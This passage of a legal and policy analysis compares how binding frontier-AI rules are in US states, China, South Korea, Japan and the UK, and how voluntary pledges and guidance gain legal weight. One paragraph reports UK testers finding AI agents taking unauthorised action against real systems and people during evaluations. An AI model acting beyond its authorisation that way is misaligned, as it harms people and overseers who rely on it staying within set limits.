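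On balance, the state laws work best against a company that makes a clear promise and quietly drops it, and do little about one that never made the promise. That weakness will matter more or less depending on what companies do with their frameworks over the next few years. Outsiders will be able to check, because companies must publish every material change online and give a reason for it. If the commitments become vaguer, New York's office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail". SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power, so the legislature there would have to amend the statute.

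## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

In these four countries, a document's title does not reliably indicate its legal force. In China, whether a company can launch a chatbot can depend on a standard marked "recommended". A Japanese statute requires companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalty for those that don't. South Korea has a binding statute, but the responsible ministry has put its fines on hold. Britain's best-known AI body, the AI Security Institute, cannot order a company to do anything.

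### How China ranks its rules

China still had no national AI statute on 4 November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. The binding rules for Chinese developers come from general statutes on cybersecurity and data, and from measures that government departments issue under those statutes.

China's Legislation Law ranks statutes below the constitution and administrative regulations below statutes. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes statutes, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, adopts administrative regulations. Departmental rules rank below both. Ministries and agencies issue these rules, often jointly, under names such as "measures" or "provisions". Companies must obey them, but a department cannot use them to impose new duties without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council.

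The ranking matters if a company challenges a penalty in court. Judges base their decisions in such cases on statutes and administrative regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, so they can decline to apply one that conflicts with higher law. Some departmental rules contain an explicit exception for higher law. Under Article 2, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which governs AI-generated and AI-altered media, applies unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

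Standards in China get their force from a separate statute, the Standardization Law. It requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, marked GB, but only encourages them to adopt recommended ones, marked GB/T.

| Type of text | Issuer | Example | Force by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Binding |
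| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network Data Security Management Regulations | Binding |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | Generative AI measures of 2023; human-like services measures of 2026 | Binding, below the two types above |
| Departmental normative document | Ministries and agencies | AI labelling measures of 2025 | Officials apply it, but it is weaker in court |
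| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content | Binding |
| Recommended national standard | State standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI safety | Not binding |
| Technical document or framework | A standards committee | TC260-003; AI Safety Governance Framework | Not binding |

### The main Chinese AI texts

The revised Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking Chinese text that deals with AI by name, but its AI provisions require very little of developers. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* notes that the revision, which added these provisions, took effect on 1 January 2026. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* summarises them as supporting basic research, improving ethics rules, intensifying risk monitoring and strengthening safety oversight.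 These are tasks for the state, so the five-tier method assigns them no tier. The rest of the law does bind a developer that runs an online service, and its fines are far higher than a department could set alone.

The generative AI measures of 2023 rank two levels lower but do more to regulate developers' conduct. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A Chinese laboratory that uses a powerful model only internally therefore has no obligations under them, whereas a large developer in California must report to the state on the catastrophic risks of internal use.

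The labelling rules are the hardest to classify. They have applied since September 2025 and require visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. They are also called "measures", but the departments issued them by notice rather than by ministerial order, which makes them a normative document, one level below a departmental rule. A company would gain little from this lower status, because the rules on AI-generated media already require labels and the accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The standard therefore has a firmer legal basis than the measures it was written to support.

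The newest departmental rule covers AI companions. Five departments published it as interim measures in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. English sources translate its title differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* uses "Human-Like Interaction Services", while Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, uses "Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services".

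*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering and work assistants are exempt if they involve no such interaction. A general assistant may therefore be exempt, but this becomes doubtful once its developer adds a persona that remembers and comforts users.

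A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service or adds such a function, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. It must also file its algorithm. If it discovers a major safety risk, it has to limit functions or stop serving users, and keep a record of what it did.

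The penalty clause reflects the measures' low rank. Authorities must first apply the penalties in statutes and administrative regulations, and can use the measures' own penalties only where those laws provide none. The measures' penalties start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. A provider that refuses, or whose breach is serious, may have to suspend the service and pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if the breach endangered life or health and caused harm. Both maximums match the general limits that the State Council set in 2021 for fines created by departmental rules, so the drafters probably set them as high as they could.

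A large developer would worry about losing access to customers rather than about fines of that size. The measures require app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. A company without the right paperwork may therefore lose access to the market before any official considers a fine.

### How a recommended standard decides a filing

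Article 17 of China's 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply that description to general chatbots and, in practice, treat filing as a condition of launching one to the public. The measures do not specify how to test a chatbot.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied the method in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, ETO AGORA's translation of the document, instructs providers making a filing to assess their services under Chapter 9 and submit the results. It says providers "must follow" its requirements, although a standards committee has no power to bind them.

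GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on that document, took effect in November 2025. A standards seller's page, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as recommended. But the standard's introduction, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), states that it supports filing and registration as well as testing and evaluation, and the standard uses "shall" almost throughout.

Two of its limits are easy to check. The provider samples each source before collecting training data from it and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The provider samples again after collection and applies the same limit. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must also be free of all 31 safety risks listed in an appendix.

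A company does not break the law if its chatbot fails a recommended standard with a pass rate of 85 percent. But the company must submit an assessment, and officials can hold up the filing if they find 85 percent inadequate. Launching anyway breaches the binding 2023 measures. The company could try to persuade the regulator that a different test shows its model to be safe, but few companies would want to delay a launch to try this.

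The standard is therefore best classed as a recognised instrument, though it is a close call. A binding rule requires an assessment, and the state has issued this standard for use in that procedure. But Article 17 does not name the standard, and no rule guarantees that a service meeting it will complete its filing, so a stricter reader could place it in a lower tier, as persuasive guidance that officials apply firmly.

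CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given China's fierce competition and rapid model releases. That doubt seems strongest for duties that leave little trace in the finished product. A regulator can question a chatbot and count the bad answers, but the answers don't show whether the company sampled every website before collecting data from it. Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, also helped draft the test.

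Meeting the standard is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Twenty-nine of the 31 risks it lists fall under the heading of illegal and unhealthy information. A model could give acceptable answers on all of them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

### Chinese guidance and drafts

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers wider dangers. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version, released on 15 September 2025, classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, calls the first version non-binding guidance. The second version is also persuasive rather than binding.

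TC260's framework may still show developers where binding rules are heading. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treats the framework as a comprehensive account of Chinese experts' views on AI risks and how to reduce them. The committee turned TC260-003 into a national standard in less than two years, so a developer that ignores its frameworks until they become standards will have little time to prepare.

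SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* explains that China's May 2026 ethics and safety guideline, TC260-005, creates no new rules. The guideline draws on existing law and common industry practice, mainly to help smaller companies.

Beijing also had several proposals under way in late 2026. The State Council did not include an AI statute among the 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year, but its plan promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, as quoted in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced work on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reported. He also said developers must disclose safety risks, incidents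 and vulnerabilities. The standards' force will depend on whether they are mandatory and whether regulators use them in filing.

Another draft would add advanced AI to China's export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict exports of the core technology of certain models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. These models would have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Running such a model abroad would count as an export, but technology already in the public domain would be exempt. If the government adopts the list, it will bind developers directly, because Chinese law requires a licence to export restricted technology.

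China's National Data Administration published draft "opinions" on 27 November. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a company that has followed the law and taken reasonable precautions against harmful output could cite that conduct as a factual basis for reducing or avoiding liability. Companies should not rely too heavily on this provision, even if it is adopted, because an agency's opinions rank below a statute and cannot cancel liability that a statute imposes.

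### South Korea: a binding duty with its fines on hold

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 32, which contains its main safety duty, requires an operator whose AI system exceeds a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

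South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which binds companies as long as it stays within the power that the Act grants. The decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as some American states do, but a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies have more room to dispute those two conditions than a count of operations.

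A ministerial notice sets out the details of the duty. Article 32 requires the minister to issue it, and Korean courts treat a notice that fills in a statute under such a delegation as binding, although in many countries a "notice" would only provide information. The ministry's guidelines on the Act have no comparable basis and are only persuasive.

Article 36 requires a company without an address or office in Korea to name a domestic representative if it meets any of several tests in the decree. These include total revenue of one trillion won in the previous year (roughly $700 million), ten billion won from AI services, or an average of one million Korean users a day. The representative submits the Article 32 results and deals with the ministry on the company's behalf. A developer could need a representative because its chatbot is popular, even if none of its models meets the tests for the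 safety duty.

The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to name a representative. If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry can fine it only for disobeying an order to stop or correct the breach.

The ministry has also announced that it will not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect and will open investigations during that period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. A foreign company that met the user test in January 2026 but had still not named a representative in December had therefore been in breach for most of the year without facing a fine.

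That company's duty is still a binding rule. The National Assembly enacted the duty and the fine, and a ministry cannot repeal either by announcing how it intends to enforce them. The announcement belongs in the enforcement-practice field, with the earliest date the grace period could end, 22 January 2027. The company should not treat the grace period as an amnesty, because its failure to name a representative continues each day and a fine imposed afterwards would be for a current breach.

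The Korean ministry has the power to impose fines and has chosen not to use it, whereas the EU's AI Act delayed the fining power itself. If the ministry fined a company halfway through the year, the company could object that it had relied on the ministry's announcement, since Korean administrative law protects legitimate expectations. That objection might defeat the fine, but the company would still have to name a representative.

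Article 30 of the same Act probably explains why the twenty-jurisdiction study was inconsistent about Korean evaluation duties. Under this article, operators should "endeavour" to have high-impact AI (systems used in sensitive fields such as health care) verified or certified before they offer it. This is only a recommendation, but the article also directs public bodies to give priority to verified or certified products when they use such AI. The recommendation is therefore a recognised instrument for companies that want government customers, though it falls well short of a general duty to test frontier models.

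### Japan: a statute without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, mostly imposes duties on the government. The cabinet must adopt a basic plan for AI, and the state must prepare guidelines that follow international norms. A headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates the work.

Article 7 covers companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business. They should try to use AI actively to improve efficiency and create new industries, and they must cooperate with measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The Act sets no penalty for refusing and gives no agency the power to order cooperation.

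Under the five-tier method, the duty to cooperate therefore counts as persuasive guidance despite the word "must", though a Japanese lawyer could still fairly call it a legal duty.

The government's main tool is Article 16, which directs the state to look into cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and, based on what it finds, to give companies guidance and advice and take other necessary measures. While the bill was before the Diet, the government indicated that it could publicly name a company in a serious case. The Act does not mention naming companies, so the legal basis for doing so is the general reference to other necessary measures.

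Publicly naming a company might work well if it depends on Japanese customers, and ministry guidance already carries great weight in Japan. But the Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with administrative guidance voluntary and forbids officials to treat anyone unfavourably for declining it. If a ministry named a company to punish a refusal, the company could argue that this was unfavourable treatment. The ministry would reply that it was only informing the public, which would be more convincing if the announcement described a real danger to users.

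In an early case in January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after the Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. It made a request because the AI Promotion Act gave it no power to issue an order. Other Japanese statutes, such as those on personal data and copyright, do bind AI companies and carry penalties, so a developer that reads only the AI Promotion Act will underestimate its duties in Japan.

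### The United Kingdom: tests without orders

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, responded differently to the same episode, opening a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. The Act lets Ofcom demand information and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But it applied because X runs a social platform. Britain has no statute that regulates a company for developing a frontier model.

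The UK's AI Security Institute was set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers of its own. It tests AI models before release because developers voluntarily give it access. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which record an intention to work together but create no enforceable duties. A separate contract, for instance on confidentiality, could bind both sides, but only because both had agreed to it.

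The institute's findings can be alarming without changing anyone's legal position. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues note that it counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. This is serious evidence about how agents behave, but it does not oblige a developer to withdraw a model, repeat a test or even reply.

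A legal order would name the company, cite the power under which it was made, state what the company had to do and by when, and carry a penalty for refusal. The company could also challenge it in court. An institute report has none of these features. The institute does not license models, so a headline such as "government testers fail model" describes only a test result. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied also lacked the power to act on its findings.

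Under this arrangement, developers may share unreleased models and candid technical details more readily, because the testers cannot fine them. The institute can change its tests as fast as the models change, without waiting for new regulations. But the arrangement depends on the developers' goodwill, and a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to withhold a model or offer access too late to be useful. The institute could complain publicly, but it might then lose access to the next model.

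Members of Parliament and peers have pressed for firmer rules. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI authority. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The government had said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced such a bill by late 2026.

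### One provision from each country

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Country | Provision | Tier | Reason | Enforcement practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of listed risks (GB/T 45654-2025) | Recognised instrument | The standard is only recommended, but it supports the assessment and filing that the 2023 measures require | Regulators have accepted filings from hundreds of services; CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable |
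| South Korea | Large foreign operators must name a domestic representative (AI Basic Act, Article 36) | Binding rule | A statute in force commands the developer and provides a fine | The ministry has suspended fines until at least 22 January 2027 |
| Japan | Companies must cooperate with government AI measures (AI Promotion Act, Article 7) | Persuasive guidance | The wording commands, but no penalty or enforcer stands behind it | Officials make requests and may publish a company's name |
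| United Kingdom | A developer agrees to let the AI Security Institute test a model before release | Voluntary commitment | No statute requires access, and the memoranda are not enforceable | The institute tests models regularly but cannot penalise a refusal |

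## How guidance and voluntary commitments gain legal weight

A regulator's guideline or a company's pledge can help decide a lawsuit even if it isn't law. Judges have rules about how much weight to give a regulator's interpretation of a statute. A company's voluntary promise can also have legal consequences, for example under negligence or contract law.

### Agency guidance in American courts

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that guidance from the official who administers a statute does not bind judges but deserves weight according to its "power to persuade". Seven employees of a Texas meat-packing plant had claimed overtime for the time they spent on site several nights a week, waiting to answer fire alarms. The lower courts held that waiting could not count as work, but the official who administered the federal wage statute had published a bulletin under which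 it sometimes could, depending on the circumstances. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a fresh decision.

The weight of an agency's guidance depends mainly on how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. A guideline that gives reasons and has stood unchanged for ten years may decide a close case, but a short FAQ that the agency posted after the lawsuit began probably won't.

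Agencies can get more deference when they interpret their own regulations, although *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) made this harder. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first claim in the early 1980s. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because of how it read the word "relevant" in its own rule on newly found records. The Supreme Court kept the doctrine but ordered the lower court to reconsider. Before deferring, judges must exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment rather than an argument made up for the lawsuit.

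*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a stronger form of deference to agencies' readings of statutes. Fishing companies had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their herring boats. The lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive under *Skidmore*. Where Congress has left a choice to the agency, judges check that the agency stayed within its authority.

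These doctrines are federal, but the main duties on frontier developers come from state statutes, whose meaning state courts ultimately decide. California's Supreme Court took an approach close to *Skidmore* in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), a case about a tax agency's published notes. If the state's Office of Emergency Services published a guide to what counts as a critical safety incident, a developer could dispute it, but arguing only that guidance isn't law would not be enough.

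### The duty to consider recommendations in the EU

Salvatore Grimaldi asked a Belgian fund to recognise his hand condition as an occupational disease. The condition was not on the Belgian list, but Commission recommendations from the 1960s had urged member states to recognise such diseases more widely. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that recommendations give people no rights they can enforce in national courts. National courts must still take them into consideration, especially when they help to interpret national measures that implement them or when they supplement binding European rules.

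Under *Grimaldi*, a judge must consider a recommendation but may still decide against it. American judges have more freedom under *Skidmore*, which lets them consult an agency's views but doesn't require it. Because *Grimaldi* dealt with recommendations, a party that relies on Commission guidelines for the AI Act would have to argue that guidelines deserve the same treatment.

Companies and governments have limited ways to challenge these texts. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a 2014 Commission recommendation on online gambling, but in *Belgium v Commission* (2018) the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the recommendation was not intended to have binding effects. National courts still have to consider the recommendation, even though Belgium could not challenge it directly. Challengers' position improved somewhat in 2021, when a French banking federation disputed guidelines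 from the European Banking Authority. The Court again ruled out a direct action, but held that a national court can ask it whether such guidelines are valid. A developer that objects to an EU guideline therefore usually has to wait for a decision based on it, or find a national case in which the guideline's validity matters.

### Reasonable care in a negligence claim

In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a voluntary text can be evidence of what careful companies do. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

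A person who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused them harm that the law compensates. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's network, and the developer had promised an outside audit but never commissioned one. The hospital can use the promise as evidence that careful developers commission audits, but it must still show that an audit would have found the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it. The developer will argue that it owed the hospital no duty, or that the criminal was the real cause. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how those arguments apply to frontier models.

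Following a voluntary text is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every AI developer followed the same weak code, a court could find all of them careless.

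American courts often admit a company's own policies as evidence, but many refuse to treat them as the legal standard, since a company with stricter rules than its rivals would then face more liability for having written them.

### A false public promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices under Section 5 of its founding statute. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) explains that deception means a misrepresentation, omission or other practice that misleads a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment.

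A broken pledge meets that definition only if it contained a claim that consumers could take seriously. "An independent firm audits our models every year" is such a claim, and it is false if no firm does. "We believe in independent testing" is closer to an opinion. A promise that a company meant but later dropped is harder to classify. The company is much safer if it announces the change than if it leaves the old promise on its website.

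EU consumer law is more explicit. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that breaks a code of conduct may mislead consumers if the commitment was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, the trader had indicated that it was bound by the code, and the breach was likely to affect a consumer's decision. The directive protects only consumers, so a business customer normally has to rely on other law.

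In the United States, a first deception case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but the order can have more force than the original promise. In 2011, Facebook accepted an order on its future conduct to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC still seems willing to use this power on AI companies. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but continues to pursue false claims about them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, which is expected to compel documents and executives' testimony.

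If the FTC finds no misleading statement or omission, it would have to prove that a practice was unfair, which is harder. Ferguson has taken a strict view of that test. Dissenting two years ago from a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing company, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*.

Securities law covers false statements to investors. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes three actions that the Securities and Exchange Commission announced in August and September. The defendants had allegedly invented trading bots, accuracy rates or a customer waiting list. These cases offer only limited guidance on how the agency would treat a broken safety pledge, which an investor might not consider important.

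### Contracts and public purchasing

A pledge becomes a contractual duty if the parties write it into a contract in terms definite enough for a court to apply. A bank that buys access to a model might require the developer to have an independent firm test each new version. If the developer skips a test, the bank can claim damages or perhaps end the contract. Third parties harmed by the model normally can't sue on that contract, and the bank may waive the breach or drop the clause at the next renewal.

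A signed document is not necessarily a contract. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as the first of their kind. Like Britain's agreements with developers, they are memoranda of understanding, so they are probably not enforceable in court.

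Governments can obtain firmer promises when a statute gives them leverage. One example is CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. It has legal authority to deal with those risks, and its agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

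Public purchasing gives a government some of the same leverage, since it can refuse to buy from a company that does not meet a standard. This has little effect on a developer that doesn't want government business or that the government cannot easily replace. It also requires tests of whether a company meets the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on this ground, because the framework's "procurement gate", like its proposed audits and evaluations, depends on prerequisites that it leaves unstated.

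### A regulator's declared enforcement policy

A regulator's announcement of how it will use a power has legal weight only if the regulator has that power and the announcement is backed by a binding rule.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement under which AI companies may break Section 5 if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed objectives. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, considers this a fairly aggressive theory. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, a company can argue in court that the theory goes beyond Section 5. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question themselves, giving the statement whatever weight it deserved under *Skidmore*. An executive order directed the FTC to write the statement within 90 days, which may make it harder to present as the product of long and careful study.

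In the EU, a declared policy can also restrict the authority that issued it. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations by departing from its published rules on setting fines. A company could make a similar argument if the Commission abandoned, without explanation, its announced approach to signatories of the EU's Code of Practice.

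American agencies generally have more freedom to change a policy statement. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court also held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A member of the public who thinks the FTC should have acted on a broken safety pledge therefore has little recourse.

Some enforcement policies reward voluntary measures. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that a new Justice Department task force will develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures in AI cases. If prosecutors give credit for outside audits, a company that commissioned them as it had voluntarily promised might face a lighter charge. The guidance is only planned in the October memorandum that set up the task force, so companies cannot count on this credit yet.

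### Seoul, Hiroshima and the NIST framework

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the total later reached 20. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. CSIS compared nine frontier AI texts and placed the commitments among the two lightest.

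The promise to publish by a certain date is easy to check, and a company that falsely claimed to have kept it could face a deception case. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to use against a company, because each company chooses its own thresholds. In a negligence case, 20 signatures would be decent evidence that careful developers write frameworks, though state law now requires the largest developers to write one.

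The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It recommends eleven actions to organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing for risks, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. Unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, the code is not a treaty. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

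Those answers may have more legal significance than the code itself, which is general and voluntary. A company that writes "we test every model for cyber risks before release" has made a specific public statement that a regulator can check against the company's records. A developer that sends no answers avoids the risk of being caught in a false statement, so the transparency scheme gives developers a reason not to disclose.

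NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind. It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no minimum standard for compliance, so a contract that merely requires a developer to "follow the NIST framework" leaves much room for dispute about what the developer must do. A better clause would name the tests and records that the customer expects.

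Legislatures have also given the NIST framework some legal effect. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. A company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through its own internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with the profile gives no protection under SB 53. Colorado's original AI statute also gave companies credit for following the NIST framework, but Moriarty notes that the state has since repealed and replaced it. A company relying on an old compliance memo therefore needs to check the new text.

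### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as chief executives Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

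The Accord sets out four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
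4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The third layer goes further than California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which only require large developers to disclose how they used outside evaluators. According to CSIS, legislators in both states included mandatory outside evaluation in the bills but later removed it.

The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord creates no federal requirement, imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish audit reports.

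The former CFIUS official thinks the accord's language is too weak to hold anyone to. In the official's reading, the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody could prove that statement false. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. But the text quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* also includes "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than the language the official criticizes. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories add that the controls will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would help the FTC argue that the companies were addressing consumers.

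The companies have since agreed to some dates, according to a White House statement of 3 December reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

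The FTC would have a stronger deception case against a company that announces in January that it has hired an auditor when it hasn't than against one that misses the deadline and says nothing. The deadline comes from a White House statement, so in the second case the FTC would have to show that the company itself had made the promise to consumers. But if a signatory copies the promise to hire an auditor into its California framework, the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

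| Instrument | Tier | Most promising route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary commitment | Negligence, as evidence of what careful developers do | Companies set their own thresholds, and a claimant must prove harm and causation |
| Hiroshima code | Persuasive guidance | Deception, through a company's published answers | A company can answer vaguely or not at all |
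| NIST framework | Persuasive guidance; its generative AI profile is a recognised instrument in Texas | Contract or public purchasing | It sets no pass mark |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Deception, if a company falsely claims to have met a commitment | Hesitant wording and no duty to publish audits |

### How well companies have kept earlier promises

It is too early to score companies on the Accord, but researchers have scored them on an earlier set of White House commitments, which the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies against eight commitments. They wrote a detailed rubric and awarded points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. For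 the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measures what outsiders can confirm, so a company that scores zero may still have kept its promise. For example, it may protect its model weights well but not disclose how, for security reasons. Even so, what outsiders can confirm is close to what a regulator or claimant would have at the start of a case.

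*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Seoul signatories never promised to meet those criteria, so the low scores are evidence of weak frameworks rather than broken commitments. The number of frameworks is better evidence of compliance. All twelve came from Seoul signatories, which suggests that eight of the 20 had still not published a comparable document months after the deadline.

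### Whether soft instruments help or replace law

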